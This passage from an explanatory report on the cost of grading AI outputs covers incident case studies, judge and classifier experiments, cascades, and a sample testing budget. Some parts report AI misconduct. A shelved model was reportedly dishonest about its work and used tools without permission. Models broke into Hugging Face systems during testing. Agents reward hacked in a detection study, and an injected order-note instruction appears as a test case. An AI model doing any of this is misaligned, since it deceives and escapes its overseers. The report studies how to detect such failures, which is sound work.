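A benchmark score also averages bad answers with many good ones. If 16% of requests are misrouted, as in the worst hour, and misrouting makes a request 10 percentage points more likely to fail, the average score drops by 1.6 points. On a 500-question benchmark where the model normally gets 70% right, the standard error is about 2 points, so developers could not reliably detect the drop from one run.

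Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, so engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers. A better grader wouldn't have changed this, because grading those answers would require the same access.

Anthropic's earlier checks had been too insensitive and had not run where the bugs were. It responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and by running evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Continuous evaluation costs money, which may be part of why Anthropic had not done it before, but Anthropic does not give that as a reason.

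One of the bugs needed a much simpler check. It sometimes made Claude insert unexpected characters, such as Thai or Chinese text in a reply to an English prompt. Anthropic added a test for these to its deployment process. A string match can find them with very little compute, though it will occasionally raise a false alarm when someone has asked for a translation. Anthropic didn't have the test earlier because either nobody had thought to look for this error or nobody had considered it likely enough. InfoQ also reports that outsiders criticized the lack of unit tests.

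### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another long decline in quality, this time in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in the product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the complaints had little in common because each change affected a different share of users at a different time.

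| Change | In effect | What the checks showed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returns to an idle session | March 26 to April 10 | Nothing wrong |
| An instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Nothing wrong |

The first change reduced the model's reasoning, and Anthropic's evaluations correctly showed that this made it slightly worse on most tasks. The company accepted the loss because long waits had made the program appear frozen. Users disagreed with the trade-off. Anthropic added notices explaining how to turn the reasoning back up, but most people kept the default. The company restored the higher setting 34 days after the change.

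The second change contained a bug. Anthropic meant to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, Claude Code deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

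A developer could have tested for the bug without a judge by simulating an idle session, sending three messages with fixed replies in place of the model's, and using a simple rule to check that the later requests still contained the agent's recent reasoning. The difficult part is thinking to test that combination. Xiong and colleagues found the same obstacle in open-source agents.

A more capable reviewer might also have helped. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that flagged every change would have found the bug too.

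The third change caused the failure most likely to have been missed because of the cost of grading. Anthropic told Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After the release, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

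Detecting a drop that small takes many tasks. If the agent solves 67% of tasks instead of 70%, for example, a team needs about 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 tasks per version, the chance is only about 17%. Running both versions on the same tasks somewhat reduces the number needed, because both tend to fail the hardest ones.

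Running 3,800 tasks on each of two versions would cost about $15,000 at $2 per run, slightly more than the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Nearly all of that pays for the agent's work, since unit tests can grade the results for almost nothing. Testing every line of a long set of instructions would multiply that cost. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to these instructions. It also plans a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.

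#### An outside analysis that points to February

Anthropic's timeline may be incomplete. On April 2, three weeks before the company's explanation, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public complaint about Claude Code based on 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 sessions. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo dated the decline to updates in February. The earliest change in Anthropic's account is from March 4. Laurenzo's analysis may have picked up a harmless change in how Claude Code worked, or Anthropic may have left out a cause.

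LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of silently degrading Claude Code for seven weeks. This is only partly fair, because Anthropic had told users in the program about the first change and the reasons for it, and it released the second without knowing it had a bug. But users had no general explanation until late April, and many assumed the problem was their own.

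### Garbled text and goblins

In 2026, users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex programming tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's own account, puts the rate at about 3 to 5 in 10,000 requests. Engineers could not reproduce the errors in the standard test environment. The errors appeared only when the servers were handling many requests at once, and the team needed weeks to find the causes.

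A simple program can recognize most garbled text, so grading was not the obstacle. At 4 errors per 10,000 requests, developers would need about 7,500 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, even with a perfect grader. Those outputs would have to come from a heavily loaded system, because more tests in the standard environment won't help if the error never occurs there.

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a problem that did not lower any of OpenAI's evaluation scores. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in metaphors. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since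 the launch of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI did not consider the first increase in mentions of goblins alarming at the time. After the release of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase, and OpenAI found that much of it came from an optional "Nerdy" personality. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as all other responses.

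The cause was a grader, a reward OpenAI used during training to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward was higher for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other outputs on the same problem. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees soon noticed goblins in its responses too.

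The goblins did little harm, and a word count, the cheapest possible grader, could measure them. But OpenAI had to know which word to count, and it learned that from people who had read the outputs.

### Where the cost of grading mattered

The table assigns causes on the evidence in these accounts. Some failures had more than one.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Could the cost of grading explain it? |
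|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | No check for sycophancy, then a vague warning that OpenAI overruled | Very unlikely |
| Claude sent to the wrong servers | Insensitive evaluations that did not run continuously on live systems | Possibly in part |
| Unexpected characters from Claude | No check for them | No, a string match was enough |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | A known loss that Anthropic accepted | No |
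| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | No check of resumed sessions over several turns | No, a fixed rule was enough |
| Short replies in Claude Code | A broad evaluation that ran too late | Possibly, but most of the cost is in running the agent |
| Garbled text from GLM-5 | No adequate check under heavy load | No, but creating the load costs money |
| Goblins | No check at first, then a finding that OpenAI did not consider serious | No, a word count was enough |

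Cost plausibly explains only two of these eight failures. Both were Anthropic's, and the company doesn't give cost as a reason for either. In both cases, a better check would mainly have required producing more outputs.

This sample can't show how often cost matters in general, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu all develop their own models and can use them as judges. A small team that pays for every judge call may well skip checks that OpenAI would run.

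The sample also includes only failures that somebody noticed and a company chose to publish. Users can see flattery, forgetfulness and garbled text, but usually not that an agent skipped an identity check and happened to serve the right customer. Final-state graders also miss failures of that kind, so they are probably much rarer in incident reports than in practice.

The companies also choose how to describe the cause. A missing evaluation is easier to admit than a decision to save money or meet a deadline, and outsiders rarely have the records to check the explanation. Laurenzo's analysis was unusual because it came from a user with thousands of logged sessions.

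### The release that OpenAI canceled

Pre-release tests sometimes lead developers to withhold a model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to release it in October, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

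*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes two problems with the model, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of both problems, which *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports.

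Both problems can occur even when the final result is right, so to catch them a grader has to compare the agent's actions with its instructions and with what it told the user. The news reports don't say whether people, judges or fixed rules did the grading, so the case doesn't show that any particular kind of grader is good enough.

OpenAI used the results differently than it had in the GPT-4o case. In May 2025, it wrote that it had used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to block a launch, and promised to change this. In 2026, poor deception results helped stop a model that was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Giving up such a model costs far more than grading it. Zeff reports that OpenAI will instead work on the safety of its future models, which it expects to be even more capable.

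Outsiders can't tell whether the decision was right, because the model never reached users. A false alarm would have produced the same announcement.

### Outside testers with days instead of weeks

Developers also give independent testers access to some models before release. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting much less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model, with a limit on requests, and reach it before finishing a thorough evaluation.

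Under a rate limit, the length of the testing period greatly affects what testers can detect. Suppose a tester's share of the limit is five requests a minute and each agent run takes 200 requests. The tester can complete 108 runs in three days and 756 in three weeks. If the agent does something dangerous in 1 run in 200, a tester with a perfect grader has a 42% chance of catching it at least once in three days and a 98% chance in three weeks. Making the grader free would not change these odds, because the limit applies to producing the runs.

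Some tests are too expensive to build. A company asked EquiStamp, which evaluates models for developers, to build a harder version of a popular security benchmark in which models have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. Checking whether an attack worked would cost very little by comparison.

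Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, says testing periods are short and access is limited because developers let outsiders test their models voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them. A tester with more money for grading would still have no right to another two weeks of testing.

Even a long test just before release can come too late to prevent harm. Axios reports that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test the week before. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a badly behaved model could do harm then or during the developer's own evaluations.

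## Experiments with cheaper grading

Most of the failures in those incident reports needed a different check rather than a cheaper one. Cheaper grading helps a team that already has a good check but can't afford to run it often enough. It can simplify the judge's prompt, pay less for each call, replace the judge with a trained classifier, or use the judge only when a classifier is unsure. Experiments with each of these methods have produced large savings. But most of them report average accuracy or error, which barely changes when a grader stops catching a rare, severe failure.

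### One rubric in one call

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research institute RAND compared five ways of prompting a model judge to score open-ended answers. They used five models and four benchmarks that experts had already graded: 596 HarmBench answers, 235 school essays, 48 answers about biology techniques, and the logs of 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 on three of the benchmarks. "Error" is the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the whole scale.

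| Method | How it works | Error, HarmBench | Error, essays | Error, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | One call with the instructions, the scale and the answer | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.120 |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 0.436 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| List of items | One yes-or-no call for each point the answer should contain | not tested | not tested | 0.144 |
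| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the rubric into weighted criteria | 0.235 | 0.136 | not tested |
| DSPy | A program searches for the prompt that works best on synthetic examples | 0.469 | 0.202 | 0.122 |

The single rubric is the cheapest method, and it was usually the most accurate or close to it. Its advantage was large on HarmBench, but on the essays metaprompting did just as well. RAND's headline result, that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing it with two weak graders, GPT-4.1 nano and an older open model trained for grading.

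Splitting the task did help some smaller models. On the biology answers, asking about one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. Splitting also helped in Mu's tests of JADES. This may be because JADES writes new sub-questions for each harmful request, while RAND's decomposition applied the same general criteria to every answer.

To compare the judge, GPT-4.1, with people, Dev and colleagues paid three administrative assistants $60 an hour to grade 47 essays each. Each assistant needed about five hours, so one set of grades cost $300. GPT-4.1 graded the same number of essays in 10 seconds for $0.19, and its error was about 3 percentage points lower than the assistants'. For the biology answers, three research assistants without advanced training in biology cost $240 each, and GPT-4.1 cost $0.16. GPT-4.1's error was 1.5 points lower, but the test was too small to reliably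 detect a difference of less than 8 points. Even if the human graders were paid typical crowd-work rates, GPT-4.1 would be about 400 times cheaper.

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest using model judges to replace or assist nonexpert graders. They didn't compare model judges with people on harmful answers, so their results offer little support for replacing people in safety tests.

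The average errors could also hide a serious loss of recall. Suppose 1% of the HarmBench answers were a severe kind of failure and GPT-4.1 gave all of them the lowest score. That would add at most 0.01 to its average error of 0.098, which is less than that average's margin of about 0.017 either way.

Metaprompting may have caused a much larger loss. With it, four of the five models had almost the same error on HarmBench, 0.436 or 0.437. People had labeled about 45% of these answers as failures, so a judge that passed every answer by scoring it zero would have an error of about that size. The rewritten rubric may therefore have led four different models to pass nearly everything. Dev and colleagues conclude only that metaprompting can add noise, but a count of missed failures would show whether this happened.

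### Paying less for the same call

Most of a judge's prompt consists of instructions, grading criteria and examples that stay the same, and only the output being graded changes. The discount for text stored from an earlier request is often 50% to 90%, but it applies only if the new request begins with exactly the same text.

Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient*, from October 2026, describes how the company used this discount in its Foundry evaluation service. The service's prompts had placed the output near the top, so the provider had to reprocess all the criteria and examples below it each time. Microsoft moved the fixed text to the front. In its evaluations of agents, the share of prompt tokens that qualified for the discount rose from under 1% to about 70% on a typical day, which would reduce input costs by 35% to 63%. Short prompts don't benefit, because Microsoft's Azure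 requires the repeated opening to be at least 1,024 tokens long.

The judge still receives the same words, so reordering the prompt should reduce recall little, if at all. But prompt order can affect a judge's verdict, and Microsoft's published check compared scores before and after the change on only 38 cases, five to seven for each of six evaluators. Every score stayed the same. By the rule of three, up to about 8% of scores could still change, and 38 cases are unlikely to include a rare failure. Since Microsoft is describing a product it sells, a team should repeat the comparison on its own known failures.

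Microsoft also shortened the judge's output. Output tokens cost four to six times as much as input tokens, and a compact table format used about 30% fewer output tokens than JSON, a common data format that repeats the name of every field.

A third way to cut the cost of grading is to have the judge apply five or six sets of criteria in one call. Elshafey, Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues tested this at Microsoft in *Evaluate More, Spend Less*, and the company reports that it cut input tokens by 61% to 71% and waiting time by 36% to 46%. Combining criteria changes the judge's task more than reordering does. For example, a judge that rates an answer's style highly might then grade its safety more leniently, so a team that combines the two questions should check the safety verdicts separately.

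### Decision models in place of judges

A team can save more by replacing the judge with a decision model, a classifier grader that takes a question and a list of permitted answers and returns a probability for each answer without explanation. Decision models became widely available in 2026. That November, Kim and Qardahji announced a public preview of Microsoft's own decision model in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*.

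*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three small, fast model judges. Each grader made the same 5,003 judgments, each applying one criterion to one text. The texts came from nine human-labeled sets, or panels, including chemistry answers, health advice from chatbots, essays by English learners, and conversations. The table gives each grader's total cost and time, and its accuracy on the two panels with yes-or-no criteria.

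| Grader | Cost of 5,003 judgments | Time | Accuracy, chemistry | Accuracy, health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Decider | $0.06 | about 2.5 minutes | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | 14 minutes | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | 105 minutes | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | 16 minutes | 76.1% | 79.6% |

Rao and Callison-Burch ran the judges in two setups, with one criterion per request (as in the table) and with all of a text's criteria in one request. Across both setups, the judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. In each setup, each decision model was compared with three judges on nine panels, and it was significantly less accurate than the judge in at most 6 of the 27 comparisons. Sending all the criteria together cut Luna's and Gemini's costs by about 45% and DeepSeek's by about 18%,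 and hardly changed how often the decision models won or lost.

These results don't show that the graders are equally good. In the one-criterion setup, 11 of Jev's 27 comparisons were inconclusive, meaning there was not enough data to establish either a difference or a close match. In other cases, every grader did poorly. On HelpSteer2, a panel of chatbot replies, a program that always gave the same score would have been right 60% of the time. Only the Decider beat that, at 63%, and its training data included labels from HelpSteer2.

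Graders with equal accuracy could also differ in recall. Rao and Callison-Burch counted two graders as closely matched if their accuracy probably differed by less than five points. The health panel contains 406 judgments, 50 of which concern referrals to emergency care. If 10 of those 50 were real failures and a grader missed them all, its accuracy would drop by only 2.5 points, and it could still count as a close match for a judge that caught all 10.

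### A small detector for reward hacking

An agent is reward hacking when it earns a passing grade by exploiting the check instead of doing the task, for example by copying the expected output from a test file. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter model on a laptop to detect reward hacking in transcripts of agents working on command-line tasks. The model converts each transcript into 128 numbers, which a simple formula turns into a probability of hacking. They compared it with a GPT-5.4 judge that reasoned at length.

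In the table, "separation" measures how well a detector's scores distinguish hacks from acceptable runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives recall when the threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector and test set | Separation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, all 690 test runs | 0.947 | 0.83 |
| Small model, 442 of those runs | 0.965 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 judge, the same 442 runs | 0.951 | 0.71 |
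| Small model, all 690 runs, agents' reasoning removed | 0.621 | 0.09 |

The small model did at least as well as the judge on the same runs. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one reports recall directly. Likewise, in SORRY-Bench, a small fine-tuned model matched GPT-4o on data similar to its training data.

In the 248 runs missing from the judge's test, agents were instructed to hack but did not earn a reward by hacking. The judge gave these runs a median suspicion score of 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.05 for ordinary runs. Belenky and colleagues excluded them because they thought it would be unfair to count these flags as false alarms. They say the agents refused to hack, but the dataset's description includes attempts that earned no reward. Some agents may therefore have tried to cheat and failed, and the judge would have been right to flag those runs.

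Leaving out these runs therefore helped the judge, but it also made the test easier for both detectors. All 223 hacks came from agents instructed to hack, and all 219 acceptable runs came from agents without that instruction, so a detector could do well by noticing traces of the instruction. To reduce this risk, Belenky and colleagues had already removed 1,246 of the 3,632 hacking transcripts (34%) because the agent's text still referred to its assignment. The small model's results on all 690 runs are better evidence, since that set includes agents that were instructed to hack but failed.

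No agent in the data decided to hack without being instructed to, which is the case developers most need to catch. Such an agent might not write about its plan, and the small model depends heavily on what agents write. Removing the agents' reasoning cut the small model's recall from 0.83 to 0.09. Belenky and colleagues trained a new version without the reasoning, but its recall was only 0.23. In the dataset's published results, model judges still had a recall of 0.44 without the reasoning, although on a somewhat different set of runs. When the reasoning was rewritten in neutral language and the commands were kept the same, the small model missed 7 of 30 hacks it had previously detected.

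The small model also accepts at most 4,096 tokens, while Belenky and colleagues put the typical transcript given to the judge at around 10,000. The small model probably never receives the end of a long run, so it could miss cheating by an agent that behaved well at first.

The reported cost advantage, a factor of about 10,000, is a rough estimate. It compares a judge's price of about one cent per transcript with the cost of electricity for one pass through the small model, about a ten-thousandth of a cent. It leaves out the cost of hardware and training. Belenky and colleagues say the true factor could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000.

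### Why graders repeat each other's mistakes

Adding a judge can recover a classifier's misses only if the judge is right on cases the classifier gets wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch thought decision models might make different mistakes from judges, because decision models answer without writing out any reasoning.

To find out, they took each decision model's 12 most confident mistakes on each of seven panels with graded scales, for a total of 84 mistakes per model. Three judges assessed the same items, giving 252 verdicts per model. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 verdicts (96.0%) and the Decider's in 218 (86.5%).

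Some repetition would happen by chance, because most of the scales have only three to five levels and most of the graders tended to score lower than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated the chance rate from how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. If the mistakes were independent, the judges would have repeated 50.3% of Jev's answers and 47.9% of the Decider's. More expensive judges from the same three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% and 79.8%.

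Several causes are possible, and the study can't separate them:

- Some of the mistakes may be reasonable answers. On the panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes were on items where the raters had disagreed.
- The graders may lack the same information. On the essay panel, for example, trained raters may have followed conventions that the written rubric leaves out.
- The graders may have learned from similar data. Perplexity's training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger relative of Luna, to label some of the Decider's training examples.

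A classifier and a judge can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that both are right, as Schwinn and colleagues also found for safety graders. Suppose a classifier misses 40 failures. A judge with a recall of 0.9 would catch 36 of them if its errors were independent of the classifier's, but only four if it repeated 90% of the classifier's misses.

These repetition rates come mostly from essays and conversations, so they may not apply to dangerous outputs. On the health panel, the judges repeated only 44.4% of the Decider's most confident mistakes, still more than the 24.8% expected by chance. A team should test a second grader on failures the first one missed before relying on it to catch them.

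### How a cascade works

A cascade uses a cheap grader for every output and an expensive one for only some of them. With a classifier and a judge, it has three steps:

1. The classifier returns a verdict and a confidence, a number that should be higher when the verdict is more likely to be right.
2. The software compares the confidence with a threshold that the team has chosen, such as 0.9. If the confidence is at or above the threshold, the classifier's verdict stands.
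3. If the confidence is lower, the software sends the output to the judge, and the judge's verdict replaces the classifier's. This is escalation.

If the classifier costs c₁ per output, the judge costs c₂, and the software escalates a share e of the outputs to the judge, the average cost per output is c₁ + e × c₂. If the judge costs 30 times as much as the classifier and the software escalates 30% of outputs, the cascade costs about a third as much as using the judge on every output.

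The cascade and the judge can differ in accuracy only on outputs that the software doesn't escalate. On those outputs, the cascade gains accuracy relative to the judge when only the classifier is right and loses accuracy when only the judge is right. If the classifier and the judge make mostly the same mistakes, both cases are rare, and the cascade is about as accurate as the judge but cheaper.

Rao and Callison-Burch found this pattern when they used their recorded verdicts to simulate cascades that started with Jev. In each panel with graded scales, the best cascade kept at most 14 verdicts that Jev got right and the judge got wrong. Across all their setups with the small judges, no cascade beat the most accurate single grader by more than 2.7 percentage points. That figure is optimistic because they chose the threshold on the same data they used to measure accuracy.

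When Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold on half of the texts and tested it on the rest, the largest gain in the main setup was 1.5 points. On six of the nine panels, the cascade was less accurate than the best single grader, by up to 7.3 points. Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points, partly because the Decider was already the best single grader on most panels.

The savings were much larger but varied widely. A cascade that started with Jev matched the best judge at less than half the cost on seven of the nine panels. It cost only 6.6% as much as the judge on the chemistry answers, but 99.8% as much on the learners' essays, where Jev's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. When the judge graded all of a text's criteria in one request, which lowers the judge's cost, the cascade cost less than half as much on only four panels.

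A cascade's recall can still be much lower than the judge's. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are failures, and the classifier flags 50 of them with high confidence, passes 30 with high confidence and sends the other 20 to the judge. Even a perfect judge can catch only those 20, so the cascade's recall can't exceed 70%. The 30 misses lower accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, which few tests could detect. If they are all of one kind, such as a refusal followed by help, the cascade tends to miss failures of that kind, and a better judge can't fix this.

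Confidence was least useful for finding mistakes the graders shared. Judges repeated Jev's mistakes most often when Jev was most confident, and a cascade doesn't send those verdicts to a judge. Treating fewer passes as confident would send more outputs to the judge, but the judge would often make the same mistake.

### A guarantee of human agreement

Teams often choose a cascade's threshold by guesswork. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose it that guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with people. They tested it on judges that decide which of two answers is better, and the method has four steps:

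1. The team chooses the highest rate of disagreement with people that it can accept, such as 15%, and collects about 500 comparisons with human labels.
2. Starting with a very high confidence threshold, it looks at the labeled comparisons above the threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. If the judge disagreed on 20 of 200 comparisons, for example, the observed rate is 10%, but the 90% upper limit is about 13.3%.
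4. It lowers the threshold until the upper limit would exceed the accepted rate, and uses the last threshold that passed.

The same procedure sets a threshold for each judge in a cascade. If even the most expensive judge isn't confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The guarantee covers only comparisons that receive a verdict, and it holds with a probability the team chooses, which was 90% in these experiments.

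To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted each judge up to five times, with examples of different people's preferences, and averaged the results. This worked better than asking the judge how sure it was. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, their cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 trials, but left 37% of the comparisons without a verdict. People disagreed with each other more often about these comparisons, so it made sense to send them to human graders.

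Prompting every judge five times made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as prompting GPT-4 once per comparison. With one prompt per judge and a target of 80%, the cascade cost 21.5% as much as GPT-4 alone and gave a verdict on 78% of the comparisons. These figures include only payments to OpenAI, not the cost of running Mistral-7B.

The guarantee depends on the labeled comparisons being a random sample of the kind of material the judge will grade later. Jung and colleagues tested one case where this isn't true, by choosing the threshold on answers from some models and applying it to answers from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of trials. But both sets of answers came from the same site, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a new type of attack or a chatbot for a different purpose.

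Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee doesn't cover recall. If 1% of outputs are failures, a judge that confidently passes everything still meets a target of 90%. A guarantee about misses would need a sample of real failures, and 500 randomly chosen outputs would contain only about five. Even if the judge caught all five, its true miss rate could be as high as 45%.

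## Designing a cheap default that shows what it missed

A team that uses a cascade to grade cheaply may still not know how many failures it missed, so a good default also needs a way to estimate that number. The example here is an invented online shop with $2,000 a month for testing. Its customer-service agent handles 20,000 conversations a month, answering questions, changing addresses and issuing refunds of up to $100. The developers make ten code changes each working day, 20 days a month, and release a new version twice a month.

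A test conversation costs $0.05 to produce, including the model that plays the customer. To grade one, a judge model reads 8,000 tokens of transcript and company policy and writes 300 tokens. At the late-2026 prices used earlier, this costs about $0.001 with GPT-6 Luna and $0.076 with Claude Fable 5.2, or $0.038 at Fable's batch price. A human grader costs $5 per transcript, based on five minutes at $60 an hour. All of these figures except the list prices are assumptions, as are the waiting times in the table.

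| When | What runs | Graders | Waiting time | Price per run | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 300 tests with scripted model replies | Fixed rules | 1 minute | $0 | $0 |
| Every change by the team | 20 real conversations | Fixed rules | 3 minutes | $1 | $200 |
| Every night | 150 real conversations and 260 stored ones | Fixed rules and Luna; Fable 5.2 checks Luna's flags; a person reads one transcript | Until morning | $13 | $400 |
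| Before each release | 400 conversations aimed at severe failures, and the 260 stored ones | Fixed rules and Fable 5.2; people read 30 transcripts | A day | $195 | $390 |
| Live traffic | 20,000 conversations | Fixed rules and Luna; Fable 5.2 checks Luna's flags; people read 190 transcripts | Minutes for rules, a day for judges, a week for people | not a single run | $1,001 |

The total is about $1,990. Of that, $1,400 goes to people, $465 to producing the test conversations, and $127 to the model judges. If the model judges were free, the savings would pay for people to read only 25 more transcripts a month.

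### Fixed rules on every change

In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services recommend testing an agent in layers. Developers test each component by itself, then how the components work together, then the whole agent. Each layer runs only if everything below it passes. If an agent's refund function doesn't work, every refund conversation will fail, so it makes sense to find that out with a free test of the function.

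One of their examples needs no judge. A driver gives a support agent a new phone number, and the test checks the agent's log for a tool call that saves it. Developers can repeat the test in another language by translating the request, since the correct action stays the same. The engineers report that such tests are fast and easy to write, but acknowledge that their evidence is only qualitative.

The shop's scripted tests need no key, so they also run on changes from outside contributors. They can't reveal a change in the real model, so the team's own changes also trigger 20 real conversations. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect.

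Anthropic also advises developers to write a reference solution for each task, an output that should pass every grader. If the solution fails, the grader or the task needs fixing. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed such problems and used a less restrictive agent setup, the score rose to 95%.

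Anthropic generally prefers grading an agent's result over grading its steps, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody expected. Its example refund test requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund at most $100 and send a confirmation. But the result may not show that the agent skipped the identity check, so the shop can require that check before the refund and let the agent choose its other steps.

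No model judge runs on every change. A judge with a 4% false-alarm rate that graded 20 good conversations per change would raise at least one false alarm on 56% of changes, and developers would soon stop reading its flags. Randomness in the agent causes a similar problem. If the agent succeeds at each task 99% of the time, at least one of the 20 tasks will fail on 18% of changes. So an ordinary failure blocks a change only if the task fails again on a second attempt. A forbidden action, such as a refund without an identity check, blocks the change the first time it happens.

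### Targeted tests for severe failures

Before each release, the team tests for eight failures it could not tolerate, such as showing one customer another's address or following instructions a stranger has hidden in an order note. It makes 40 varied attempts to cause each one. If 10% of the attempts succeed and the graders detect 90% of the successes, the team has a 98% chance of catching that failure at least once. In ordinary traffic, the same failure might appear only once in 100,000 conversations, or about once every five months.

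The other 80 conversations are legitimate requests that resemble the attacks. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where an agent should do something and cases where it shouldn't, since testing only one kind encourages errors on the other. For example, an agent that refused every refund would pass all the refund attacks.

Fable 5.2, the better judge, grades all 400 conversations because a set this small costs only $15 to grade. People then read the conversations it flags and a random sample of the rest, up to 30 in total. The team should also use ordinary code wherever it can prevent a failure. For example, the refund function can block any payment over $100, whatever the agent requests.

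### Setting the first grader to flag more

On live traffic, Luna grades every conversation and Fable grades the ones Luna flags. Suppose that 60 of the 20,000 conversations contain a failure, and that Luna flags 90% of those 60 and 4% of the rest.

1. Luna flags 54 of the failures and 798 good conversations.
2. Fable confirms 50 of those failures and clears all but 40 of the good conversations.
3. People read the remaining 90 transcripts and confirm the 50 failures.

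The team misses ten failures, six that Luna passed and four that Fable cleared.

A false alarm from Luna costs the team $0.038 for a check by Fable and sometimes another $5 for a check by a person, but the team may never look again at a failure that Luna passes. For severe failures, the team should accept more false alarms in return for higher recall. It can ask Luna to score each kind of failure from 0 to 10 and flag the severe kinds at a lower score.

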